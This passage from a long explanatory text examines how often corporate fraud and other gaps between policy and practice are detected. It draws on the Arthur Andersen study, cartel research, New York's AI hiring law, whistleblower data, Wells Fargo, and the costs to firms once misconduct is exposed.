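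In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used this episode to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other US companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. They counted only misconduct that had begun by the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. This misconduct began before anyone expected the extra scrutiny, so the scrutiny can't have deterred it.

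Suppose that the same share of firms in both groups, *p*, was committing fraud. Let *d* be the detection likelihood at an ordinary firm and *D* the detection likelihood at a former Andersen client. Then:

- revealed fraud among other firms = *p* × *d*
- revealed fraud among former Andersen clients = *p* × *D*

Dividing the first by the second cancels the unknown *p* and leaves *d*/*D*. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, *D* is 1 and the ratio equals *d*, the normal likelihood of detection.

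Dyck and colleagues calculated this ratio for four kinds of misconduct. The counts below follow from the totals and ratios in their article.

| What came to light | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other firms (2,404) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor helped to expose | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts (clerical errors excluded) | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
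| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Accounting cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Their best estimate is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). It pools the first two rows, because new auditors are well placed to find bad accounts. They are much less likely to find something like the price-fixing at the auction house Sotheby's, whose shareholders sued because the company had not told them its revenue depended on an illegal arrangement. The SEC also had little to gain from cases involving an auditor that no longer existed. The ratios in the last two rows are therefore probably too high.

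The choice is sensible, but 168 of the 189 events behind the 0.33 figure are restatements. The figure therefore mostly reflects companies that had to correct their accounts, some of which may not have meant to deceive anyone.

### Whether a third is really a maximum

Dyck and colleagues describe their estimate of one third as an upper bound on the likelihood of detection. The scrutiny of former Andersen clients surely missed some fraud, which makes the true likelihood lower. By one estimate they cite, about a quarter of the clients kept the same audit partner, who took the account to a new firm. If the scrutiny exposed only three quarters of the fraud, *D* is 0.75, and normal detection is 0.75 × 0.33, or about 25%. Investigators probably also looked harder at all companies after Enron, which would have raised detection at the other firms above its normal level. This too would make the estimate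 too high.

The upper bound also depends on the assumption that fraud was equally common in both groups beforehand. If former Andersen clients had committed 1.5 times as much fraud as other firms, the same ratio of 0.33 would imply a normal detection likelihood of 0.5.

Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other auditors' clients on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's were not significantly worse on any of them. Four of the measures count fraud that was eventually caught, which is weak evidence here because a lax auditor's clients might commit more fraud and have less of it caught. The other four are warning signs calculated from a company's accounts, such as sales growth and unpaid customer bills, so they don't depend on anyone catching the firm. Andersen's clients looked slightly cleaner on several of these. Andersen's bad reputation doesn't show that its clients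 committed more fraud, because its criminal conviction was for obstructing justice, not for bad audits, and judges later overturned it unanimously.

From 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, the rates of revealed misconduct in the two groups did not differ significantly. If Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, some difference should have remained.

Differences in industry are more of a problem. Andersen had more clients than its rivals in communications and transport. Without these companies, the ratio for fraud exposed with an auditor's help doubles from 0.29 to 0.59 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from 1. Only seven former Andersen clients were in that category to begin with, so a few scandals in one industry could produce most of the effect. The ratio for restatements is more robust because it hardly changes, at 0.36, when these companies are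 excluded.

But an auditor who takes over a client from a notorious firm may insist on correcting debatable entries that a less worried auditor would accept. Some of the 51 restatements may therefore reflect stricter auditing rather than actual violations, which would make the ratio too low. "At most a third" is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it is less certain than the term "upper bound" suggests.

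### From detection to prevalence

Once researchers have a detection likelihood, they can turn the first equation around and divide known cases by it. Between 1998 and 2005, in an average year, 3.39% of large US companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dyck and colleagues divide this by their unrounded detection likelihood:

3.39% ÷ 0.332 = 10.2%

"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that about 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud in an average year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%), and that about two cases went undetected for every one that was found.

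The fraud in these cases is only alleged, because they were settled out of court and nobody proved intent, but Dyck and colleagues count only lawsuits that settled for at least $3 million, to exclude frivolous ones. The calculation also takes a detection likelihood based mainly on restatements and applies it to shareholder lawsuits. If it used the lawsuits' own ratio of 0.47, prevalence would be 7.2%.

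The 10% may also be too high because the two figures behind it cover different periods. The 3.39% includes fraud discovered at any point in the data, but the 0.33 is based on discoveries made in just over two years. If some frauds at ordinary firms surfaced only after 2003, the share eventually discovered is larger than 0.33, and dividing by 0.33 overstates prevalence. The size of this error depends on how many frauds take longer than two years to surface, which the article doesn't estimate.

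The rate also rises and falls around this average. The same division gives 14.6% for 2000 and 2001, at the end of the stock market boom, and 7% for 2004 and 2005. Congress tightened the rules on corporate accounts in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Dyck and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the law reduced fraud.

The definition of misconduct affects the estimates even more. Based on restatements, the calculation implies that 41% of large companies misreport in an average year, though Dyck and colleagues decline to call this misreporting severe. Among the earlier estimates they list, a survey of 169 finance chiefs put the share of public companies that manage their earnings to misrepresent performance at 18%. A statistical model by Anastasia Zakolyukina implied that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6% of the manipulation is detected. A detection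 likelihood is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of misconduct it covers.

### Yearly rates for cartels

Cartels are groups of firms that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. Economists who study them usually ask instead how likely the authorities are to catch a cartel in a given year, because a firm deciding whether to join one will weigh that risk against the profit.

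Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that a US price-fixing conspiracy had at most a 13% to 17% chance of facing federal charges in a given year. They calculated this from how long known conspiracies had lasted. For example, if the average cartel lasts a little under seven years, about 15% of cartels end each year.

Research on fines has since made wide use of the 15% figure, but many researchers have misread it as the chance that a cartel is discovered. According to *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us about the Duration of All Cartels?* (Harrington and Wei, 2017), the figure, which is approximate, is the chance that a cartel ends for any reason. Some cartels collapse because a member cheats or the market changes, and these may never be discovered. The chance of discovery must therefore be lower than 15%, unless cartels never collapse by themselves. Harrington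 admits he made this mistake in his own earlier work.

The durations also don't show how many cartels are never discovered. Suppose that 15% of cartels end each year in each of two countries. In the first, the authorities discover 12% a year and the other 3% collapse unnoticed, so the authorities eventually find 80% of all cartels. In the second, they discover 3% and 12% collapse unnoticed, so they find only 20%. The average cartel lasts equally long in both countries, so a researcher who had only the durations could not tell the countries apart. Harrington and Wei mention a brief to a US appeals court that cited this research for the claim that more than two thirds of conspiracies go undetected. The research doesn't support that claim, though it could be true.

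Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, studied cartels with a method that ecologists use on wild animals. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many turn up in later catches. For cartels, the method relies on repeat offenders. If the European Commission, which enforces competition law in the European Union, caught 40 firms both before and after 1995, all 40 could presumably still have been caught in 1995. If it caught six of them that year, the chance of capture in 1995 was about 15%. The full model also uses firms that were never caught again, by estimating how likely a firm is to have permanently left the group that could be caught.

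Ormosi's data covered 492 firms that the Commission caught between 1984 and 2005, including 94 repeat offenders. The estimated chance of capture was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%. The journal version, *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2014), extended the data to 588 firms and to 2009.

Unlike estimates based on durations, this method can show how detection changes from year to year. Ormosi found peaks in 1993 and 1998, and suggests that they may be connected with new leniency programmes, which let a cartel member escape or reduce its fine by confessing. But the estimates are for firms, not cartels, and only for firms that the Commission has caught at least once. He argues that they are an upper bound, since firms that are never caught are presumably harder to catch. The estimates could also be too low, because a firm that paused its collusion in 1995, for example, counts as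 having escaped detection that year, although there may have been nothing to detect.

According to the working paper's abstract, "less than one-fifth of all cartels are discovered". This doesn't follow from the yearly estimates, because a cartel that survives one year faces the risk of detection again the next.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that every hidden violation continues indefinitely and has a 15% chance of discovery each year. The share still hidden after five years is

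0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.44

so 56% have come to light. After ten years, only 20% remain hidden. A yearly rate that sounds low eventually exposes most cases, as long as they go on.

The 15% is only an illustration here, since Harrington and Wei showed that it overstates discovery. The calculation also assumes that every case is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half the cases have a 30% yearly chance of discovery and the other half have none. The average at the start is still 15%, but 58% of the cases remain hidden after five years, and that share never falls below 50%.

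The 0.33 from the Andersen study comes from comparing two groups of firms over a single period of about two years, so it would be wrong to compound it as a yearly rate. Doing so would imply that 87% of frauds surface within five years, which contradicts the finding that most frauds stay hidden.

### Misconduct that firms find themselves

Firms know about much more misconduct than the public does. *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct* (Soltes, 2019) uses confidential records of internal investigations shared by three large multinational companies. According to the results quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*, the companies confirmed an average of 128 cases each in 2017, of which 18 involved bribery, 16 involved accounting or reporting fraud, and 94 involved other misconduct, such as environmental violations and abuse of workers'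 rights. The broadest public database of corporate violations listed an average of two per company for that year.

Three companies are a tiny sample, and they had volunteered for a benchmarking exercise, so Soltes checked his figure of 128 against statistics from NAVEX, which runs telephone hotlines for thousands of firms. The companies in his sample averaged about 96,000 employees. At NAVEX's rate of 1.4 reports per 100 employees, a firm of that size would receive 1,344 reports a year. About 18.5% of reports concerned the kinds of misconduct he was counting, which makes 249, and firms confirmed half of the reports they investigated, which leaves 124. This is very close to 128, which suggests that the three companies were not unusual. However, many cases reach a company by other routes, so a complete count based on NAVEX's rates should be higher than 124.

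The likelihood that outsiders detect corporate misconduct can't be calculated by dividing the two public cases by the 128 internal ones, which gives 1.6%. The internal records may include minor cases, such as a salesman dismissed for paying one small bribe, while the public database lists penalties by federal agencies, which usually involve something larger. The two public cases may not be among the 128. The internal count also leaves out any misconduct the companies failed to find or chose not to investigate.

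The records are still relevant to decoupling, because each confirmed case is a breach of a rule that the company had adopted and that its own procedures detected. Many such files are privileged communications with the company's lawyers. An outsider who sees two violations in a year cannot tell whether the company committed only two or found 128 and kept nearly all of them to itself.

### New York's law on hiring software

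The most direct way to estimate how much an enforcer misses is to have someone else examine the same organizations. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public agencies, did this for a New York City law on automated hiring.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to help choose whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

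The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, covered roughly the first two years of enforcement. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews, the law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

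One divided by 17 is about 6%. Unlike the Andersen estimate, this comparison doesn't assume that two groups of firms were equally honest, because both reviewers examined the same firms. The figure is still rough, because the 17 are instances, so a single company may account for several, and "potential" non-compliance may turn out to be lawful. Even if half of them were removed, the department would have found about one in eight.

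Other violations probably escaped both reviewers. The department had particular trouble where employers neither disclosed that they used such software nor posted an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller reprinted on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, or it may not use any software that the law covers. Its website looks the same either way, and a rejected applicant cannot find out which is true. So an employer that posts an audit with a missing table is easier to catch than one that ignores the law completely.

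DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If the department now investigates more actively, known violations should rise even if employers comply better.

### How far the fraud figures carry over

None of these numbers is an estimate for lawful decoupling. The 0.33 concerns the accounts of large US companies around 2001, the cartel rates concern crimes, and the New York comparison concerns one area of city law with understaffed enforcement. A company that ignores its own policy on flexible working has usually broken no law, and no study has estimated how often outsiders discover such gaps.

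Such gaps are probably detected less often, since hardly anyone is paid to look for them. Restatements are probably the closest comparison, because a company can break accounting rules without intending to deceive. But the law requires an outside auditor to examine listed companies' accounts every year. If at most a third of misreporting comes to light even with those audits, a third is probably too high an estimate for a policy that no outsider examines.

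On the other hand, managers have less reason to conceal a lawful gap. Thousands of employees may see a firm ignore its policy, and any of them could tell a journalist. Anyone can find some gaps by comparing two documents, as with share buybacks after US companies had to report their purchases. The chance of detection must vary enormously between policies, so a single figure for all of them would mean very little.

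The method behind the Andersen estimate could transfer to other settings better than the estimate itself. It requires an event that suddenly exposes one group of organizations to much closer inspection, for reasons unrelated to their conduct. For instance, if a firm that certifies factories under ISO 14001 went bankrupt, its clients would need new auditors. A researcher could compare the serious faults the new auditors found with those found at other certified factories over the same two years. This would give an estimate of how many broken procedures ISO auditors normally miss.

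The method would not work for means-ends gaps, such as diversity training that every manager attends but that changes nothing, because there is nothing concealed for a more suspicious auditor to find. The managers may believe that the training works.

For these gaps, detection depends on evaluation:

share of means-ends gaps that come to light = share of policies that someone evaluates × chance that an evaluation recognizes a failure

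The share of failures that researchers study and the share of those studies that detect the failure can both be small. Suppose 100 companies run training programmes that achieve nothing, and researchers evaluate 20 of them. If half of these studies are too small to distinguish no effect from a modest one, only ten failures come to light. The other 90 go undetected even though the companies have hidden nothing. Carbon credits are a real example of low coverage, since most come from projects that the available studies don't cover.

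Some organizations avoid evaluation because they suspect it would show poor results. This is close to concealment, but an investigator would find no hidden figures because nobody collected any.

Local Law 144 can leave the same kind of gap even when employers obey it. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the required audits measure only whether a tool disadvantages applicants by race or gender. An employer could publish a flawless audit every year while its software screened out older or disabled applicants. Neither the city's inspectors nor the Comptroller's auditors would record a violation of this law, and the employer might not know about these effects unless someone tested for them.

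## Who exposes a gap, and what lets them see it

Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that at least two thirds of fraud at large US companies stays hidden. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), their earlier paper, examines who exposes the rest by tracing how alleged frauds at such companies came to light between 1996 and 2004.

Dyck and colleagues started from shareholder lawsuits and discarded the weak ones, which left 216 cases. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find who started the exposure, which is often not the person who became famous for it. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive many people regard as the whistleblower.

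In 64 cases the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 14% | 16% |
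| Journalists (including academic publications) | 13% | 23% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% | 6% |
| Customers or competitors | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 3% | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% | 2% |

The short sellers' share is the least certain because short sellers rarely identify themselves. Dyck and colleagues inferred 17 of the 22 short-seller cases from an unusual rise in bets against the company's shares in the three months before the news, and some of those investors may only have heard a rumour. The employees' share is probably too low, because the researchers credited a newspaper whenever its article named no source, and some of those reporters may have had a tip from inside the company.

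The table also doesn't show how often people who know about a fraud speak up. In almost every fraud, several employees know about it, so the 17% means that in most cases they all kept quiet or nobody acted on what they said.

### Employees

Employees learn about misconduct by doing their jobs, whereas outsiders have to look for it. But employees who speak up usually lose a great deal and gain nothing. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, offered what he knew to a short seller, a newspaper, a law firm and the government. Only the law firm paid him, with a small consulting contract.

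Dyck and colleagues examined 27 cases of employee whistleblowing. Ten of the whistleblowers stayed unnamed, and 14 of the other 17 said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, said he wouldn't do it again. Some of the 14 may have spoken out because the company had already dismissed them, so retaliation may not explain every case. But all of these whistleblowers decided that speaking was worth the risk, and colleagues who kept quiet may have expected worse.

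Rewards seem to change this calculation. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. In three such cases in the study, the rewards were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Jim Alderson, who received the $70 million for exposing the hospital company Quorum, had lost his job and moved to five towns in ten years.

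Government programmes pay for much of US health care, so these rewards are easier to get there than in most industries. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 health care frauds (41%), but only 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14%). The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and the typical number of management layers in an industry. The rewards did not seem to encourage baseless claims, because a smaller share of shareholder suits was frivolous in health care than elsewhere. But seven cases are very few, and doctors and nurses may also speak up out of duty to their patients.

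Stronger legal protection did not visibly increase the share of fraud cases that employees exposed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for employees who report fraud at listed companies, but their share of cases was 18% before the act and 13% after it. The later figure is based on only five cases, too few to show a real fall, but there is no sign of a rise. A law that protects an employee's current job may not protect their friendships at work or chances of promotion, and it can't save the job if the company goes bankrupt.

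The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later required the SEC to set up a programme that pays whistleblowers, according to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. Whistleblowers receive 10 to 30% of the penalties in cases where these exceed $1 million. This does little for most of the gaps described earlier, because a company that ignores its own voluntary policy usually pays no penalty from which an employee could be paid.

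### Auditors and regulators

Auditors also see inside the company, and the law requires listed companies to give them access. But half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of auditors at companies where somebody else exposed it. The company ended the relationship in about nine cases out of ten. Dyck and colleagues found no significant evidence that auditors who exposed fraud won more new clients to make up for the loss.

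Auditors exposed 6% of the frauds that ended before Sarbanes-Oxley and 24% of those that ended after it. The act barred auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit and gave independent directors the power to hire and fire them. The collapse of Arthur Andersen had also just shown auditors that a scandal could destroy their own firms. These changes happened at almost the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. But the rise fits the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported more pollution once factories no longer chose and paid them.

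Industry regulators, such as those responsible for medicines or aviation, exposed twice as many frauds as the SEC. They can demand a company's records for other reasons, such as checking a drug's safety, and may find in them that the company has misled its investors. The SEC must choose which of thousands of companies to investigate, often using only their published accounts. Dyck and colleagues could not trace the officials' later careers, so they could not tell whether officials gain or lose by exposing a fraud.

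### Journalists and investors

Journalists work mostly from public documents and from what people tell them. They are the only group in the study whose careers clearly benefited from exposing fraud. Within a year, 3 of the 17 journalists who exposed a fraud (18%) had moved to a better job and none had moved to a worse one. Among colleagues in similar positions, 10% had moved to a better job and 12% to a worse one.

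A reporter gains more from exposing a famous company, so small organizations can't expect the same attention. The typical fraud that journalists exposed was large, with a median penalty of $145.5 million, against $34 million for all 152 cases. Nearly all the newspaper exposures appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*, perhaps because a large newspaper can more easily withstand pressure or the loss of an advertiser. Before *Fortune* magazine published its first critical article on Enron, three of the company's executives flew to New York to persuade the editors that the reporter was wrong.

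Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around an exposure, so a shareholder who reveals a fraud loses money and would usually do better to sell quietly. Short sellers profit from the fall, but they have to find the fraud from outside the company and may face a lawsuit if they make a public accusation.

Financial analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, know more about the companies they follow. Half of those who exposed a fraud were already in a leading magazine's ranking of the best analysts, compared with about 10% of other analysts who followed the same companies. Exposing a fraud did not make the analysts more likely to be promoted. Banks and other lenders exposed none of the frauds.

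### Customers and outside researchers

Customers see what the company does to them, such as a false invoice or a missing delivery. A customer who complains may get a refund and then have no reason to take the matter further. Each customer also sees only one transaction, so a wrong invoice looks like a mistake.

Academic researchers have little detail about any one company but have data on thousands. Dyck and colleagues mention the finance professor Erik Lie, whose work drew attention to the backdating of stock options. A stock option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. A company backdates an option by secretly picking an earlier date when the price was lower, which makes the option worth more. Any single grant could be well timed by luck, but Lie could show that grants as a whole came just before price rises too often for luck to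 explain.

Researchers benefit from exposing a gap because they can publish the finding, and they usually don't work for the company they expose. But they can't demand documents. And unlike the road tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars, a pattern across many companies doesn't identify any particular company.

### When the employer is the victim

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly asks its members about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, internal audits 15% and reviews by management 13%. No other method, including external audits, exposed more than 5%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of all cases.

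The frauds in the ACFE survey are mostly against the employer. In 90% of cases somebody stole or misused the organization's assets, while only 6% involved false financial statements. An employee who sees a colleague stealing can tell a supervisor, who normally wants the theft to stop. If the misconduct benefits the company, the supervisor may be taking part in it. This difference in supervisors' willingness to listen probably explains much of why tips play such a large part in the survey.

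Even within the survey, frauds by owners or executives lasted a median of 23 months before anyone detected them, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. Executives may hide their schemes better, but they can also block an investigation or make people afraid to start one.

Detection inside an organization also seldom leads to publicity. According to ACFE, the media learned of the fraud in 1% of cases. The survey can't measure how many frauds go undetected, and responding members choose which case to describe.

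### Wells Fargo's unauthorized accounts

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, did not allow its employees to open accounts that customers hadn't asked for. It also gave them sales targets that many felt they could not meet in any other way. The practice continued for years after people inside the bank knew about it:

- In 2004, the bank's internal investigators warned in a memo that cheating on sales targets was increasing and that employees felt they could not reach the targets honestly.
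- In 2010, examiners from the bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked a senior executive about some 700 whistleblower complaints. The regulator later admitted that it had not followed up properly.
- In December 2013, the *Los Angeles Times* published an investigation into the sales pressure, for which its reporter had interviewed 28 former and seven current employees.
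- In May 2015, the city attorney of Los Angeles sued the bank.
- In September 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle with the city and federal regulators. Employees had opened as many as 2.1 million unauthorized accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*.

More than nine years passed between the memo and the newspaper investigation, and almost three more passed before the penalty. The bank's independent directors then commissioned an inquiry. Its report, Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), draws on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents, which gives some idea of how much evidence the bank already had.

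Wells Fargo fired 5,300 employees over the cheating, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo Lawyers Were Too Cost Focused, Report Says* (2017), which adds that the inquiry criticized the bank's lawyers for concentrating on costs and missing the big picture. Thousands of dismissals for the same offence were better evidence that the targets were causing it than that the policy was working, but someone had to consider the cases together and be willing to change the targets. A manager who saw each case as one dishonest employee could draw the opposite conclusion.

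The newspaper combined what 35 employees each knew. Many had already left the bank and so had less to lose. The article also reached city lawyers who could sue and obtain the bank's documents, and did not depend on its sales.

### What makes inspectors find more

Inspectors are supposed to make exposure less dependent on individual courage. Many international brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check compliance with codes of conduct on matters such as working hours and safety. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined why some audit teams report more violations than others. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. In a later summary, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) say that teams reported fewer violations when

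- the team had been to that supplier before
- its members had less experience or training
- all of its members were men
- the supplier, not the buyer, paid for the audit.

Auditors with more training in auditing found significantly more violations, but those with higher educational credentials did not, according to *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an article on an earlier version of the study.

A brand that compares two factories by their number of violations may therefore partly be comparing their auditors. The factory with the worse record may have been audited by a well-trained team on its first visit there. Audit firms presumably don't assign teams to factories at random, so this study is weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat study, but the two agree on the effect of who pays the auditor.

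### Workers who hid better methods

Watching people more closely can also make it harder to learn what they do. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein of Harvard Business School studied a huge mobile phone factory in China, where managers could see the whole floor. He had students take jobs on the production lines without telling the other workers that they were researchers. The students discovered that workers had found faster ways to assemble phones than the official method, but went back to it when a manager came near.

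The workers had little to gain by sharing their improvements. They would have had to explain each one to a manager, who might have told them to stop. Bernstein then tested the effect of letting managers see less by hanging curtains around a few randomly chosen lines. Output on those lines rose by roughly 10 to 15% compared with the other lines.

The workers' departures from the official method were a case of policy-practice decoupling that helped the factory reach its goal. A manager who walked past saw perfect compliance. If managers had visited more often, the workers would have followed the official method more and made fewer phones. The students learned about the gap because the workers took them for colleagues with no power over them.

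The experiment covered a few lines in one factory, and managers could still count how many phones each line produced. Curtains would be a poor idea where they hide a practice that harms somebody but doesn't show in the output, such as skipping a safety check.

### Conditions for exposure

The cases that came out involved people who could see the practice, had a reason to speak and reached an audience able to act, but one person seldom meets all three conditions. Wells Fargo's employees saw the practice, but many risked their jobs by complaining, and the managers they complained to needed the sales. The newspaper had a reason to publish, but it relied on employees to tell it what was happening, and neither it nor the employees could fine the bank.

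The number of people who know about a gap matters too. Suppose that 20 employees know about a fraud, and each has a 2% chance of telling an outsider in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them speaks is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

If each of 200 employees independently has a 2% chance of reporting a gap, the chance that at least one reports it is 98%. But employees don't decide independently. If a company fires the first person to complain, the others may keep quiet. More witnesses also don't help if the people they tell fail to act. The federal regulator had heard about hundreds of complaints against Wells Fargo by 2010, but employees kept opening unauthorized accounts.

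Gaps that break no law may persist because regulators can't penalize them and few newspapers would find them interesting. Employees are probably best able to act, if enough of them are willing to complain together or leave.

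## What organizations pay once a gap is exposed

Once a gap is exposed, regulators may fine the organization and shareholders may sue. Customers, suppliers and lenders may leave or insist on better terms, and employees may stop taking the rules seriously. The total cost varies widely. US companies caught falsifying their accounts lost far more in market value than in legal penalties, while companies caught polluting lost little beyond the penalties. A company that ignores a lawful policy of its own may pay nothing, and the policy may even help it in court.

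### False accounts

Between 1978 and 2002, US federal authorities opened 585 cases against companies for misreporting their finances. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) calculates what these cases cost the companies. Regulators fined only 47 of the companies, and the median fine was $890,000. Shareholder lawsuits were more common, and the average settlement was $37.7 million. Together, fines and settlements averaged about $23.5 million per company across all 585.

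Share prices fell by much more than this. They dropped by an average of 25%, adjusted for market movements, on the day the first sign of trouble became public. Platinum Software lost 64% when it announced that four top officers were leaving and that it had to correct its published results. Prices usually fell again when a company disclosed an investigation or the authorities brought charges. Karpoff and colleagues counted only the falls on these days, because the average case lasted more than four years and many other things affect a share price in that time. For the 384 companies with enough data, these falls totaled 38% on average.

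Part of this fall only corrects the earlier overvaluation and is not a penalty. Suppose investors value companies in an industry at 1.5 times their assets. A company with assets of $100 million should be worth $150 million, but if it falsely reports assets of $110 million, investors will value it at $165 million. When they learn the truth, its value will drop by $15 million even if they don't penalize it for the deception. Karpoff and colleagues estimated this correction from each company's largest annual asset write-off after the misreporting.

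The 384 companies lost $152.5 billion in total. Fines and settlements account for about 9% of this, and the correction of the companies' inflated value for about 25%. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the other two thirds to lost reputation, meaning the future income a company loses because customers, suppliers and investors will deal with it only on worse terms. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost on average that dollar plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation.

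The $2.71 reputational loss is what remains after subtracting everything else, so it includes any cost the researchers missed. Unreported legal fees are not a serious problem, because reputation would still make up more than half of the loss even if those fees equaled all the fines and settlements combined. Other bad news released the same day matters more. At Platinum Software, some investors may have sold because four senior people were leaving, regardless of the accounts. Some companies also falsify their accounts because the business is already failing, and their shares would have fallen anyway.

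Karpoff and colleagues tested this last possibility by looking only at the 194 companies that survived until their cases ended. Among these, reputation made up an even larger share of the loss, 73%. The other 190 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so the study misses some of their losses. But a sudden crash in the share price may also attract investigators, in which case the sample contains too many companies with large losses. The exact split is uncertain, but the legal penalties are so small by comparison that the main finding would hold even if the estimates were far off.

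### Pollution

In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) asked the same question about companies that broke environmental law. These companies' shares also fell, but the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties, and companies with larger penalties lost more.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, describes a study of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. Where the researchers could find the penalties, these averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, compared with an average loss in share value of 0.62%. After excluding cases that first became public when the company settled, the researchers attributed about a fifth of the loss to reputation, but this was not statistically distinguishable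 from zero. The fall in the share price did not depend on what kind of harm the company had done.

The original sample came from a single newspaper and ended before social media and sustainable investing became widespread. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with more recent data and also found no significant loss of reputation on average. Share prices fell by less than in the original study, although both developments might have been expected to increase the reputational penalty.

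### Who is harmed

The usual explanation for the difference is that false accounts harm people who do business with the company, while pollution mostly harms people who don't. A bank that lends a company $500 million relies on its accounts to judge the risk. If the accounts turn out to be false, the bank may ask for two percentage points more interest on the next loan of that size, which would cost the company $10 million a year. Suppliers may want payment in advance. But if the same company has poisoned a river, then apart from the effect of the fine, its loans are about as safe as before, and its customers get the same product. The people living downstream can't make the company pay for the harm unless they can sue.

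Differences among the companies with false accounts support this explanation. Lost reputation made up a larger share of the loss at companies that spent money on research or had large intangible assets, such as brands and patents. Customers and suppliers of these companies have to take more on trust, because it is hard to write a contract that covers everything they care about. This evidence is fairly weak, because neither result was significant at the usual 5% level. Companies with more debt also lost more, as would be expected if their lenders had become suspicious.

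The two kinds of case also differ in how much deception they involve. Falsified accounts show that a company's managers are willing to lie, whereas a leaking tank may show only that they are careless. Lenders might punish any dishonesty, in which case accounting fraud would cost companies more even if it made no difference who the victims were. Comparing companies that lied about their pollution with companies that polluted openly could separate the two explanations. The case of Volkswagen's emissions software is not a clean test, because the company deceived car buyers as well as regulators.

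If the explanation is right, exposure will be a weak deterrent to many of the gaps in earlier sections. Children on cocoa farms don't buy chocolate from the companies whose child labour policies fail to protect them, and people who breathe the air near a certified factory are mostly not its customers. Companies should lose more from exposure when the victims can take their business elsewhere, as Wells Fargo's customers could after employees opened accounts in their names. Workers are somewhere in between, because they deal with the company every day but many can't easily leave when it ignores its own safety code.

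### How an empty policy can protect an employer

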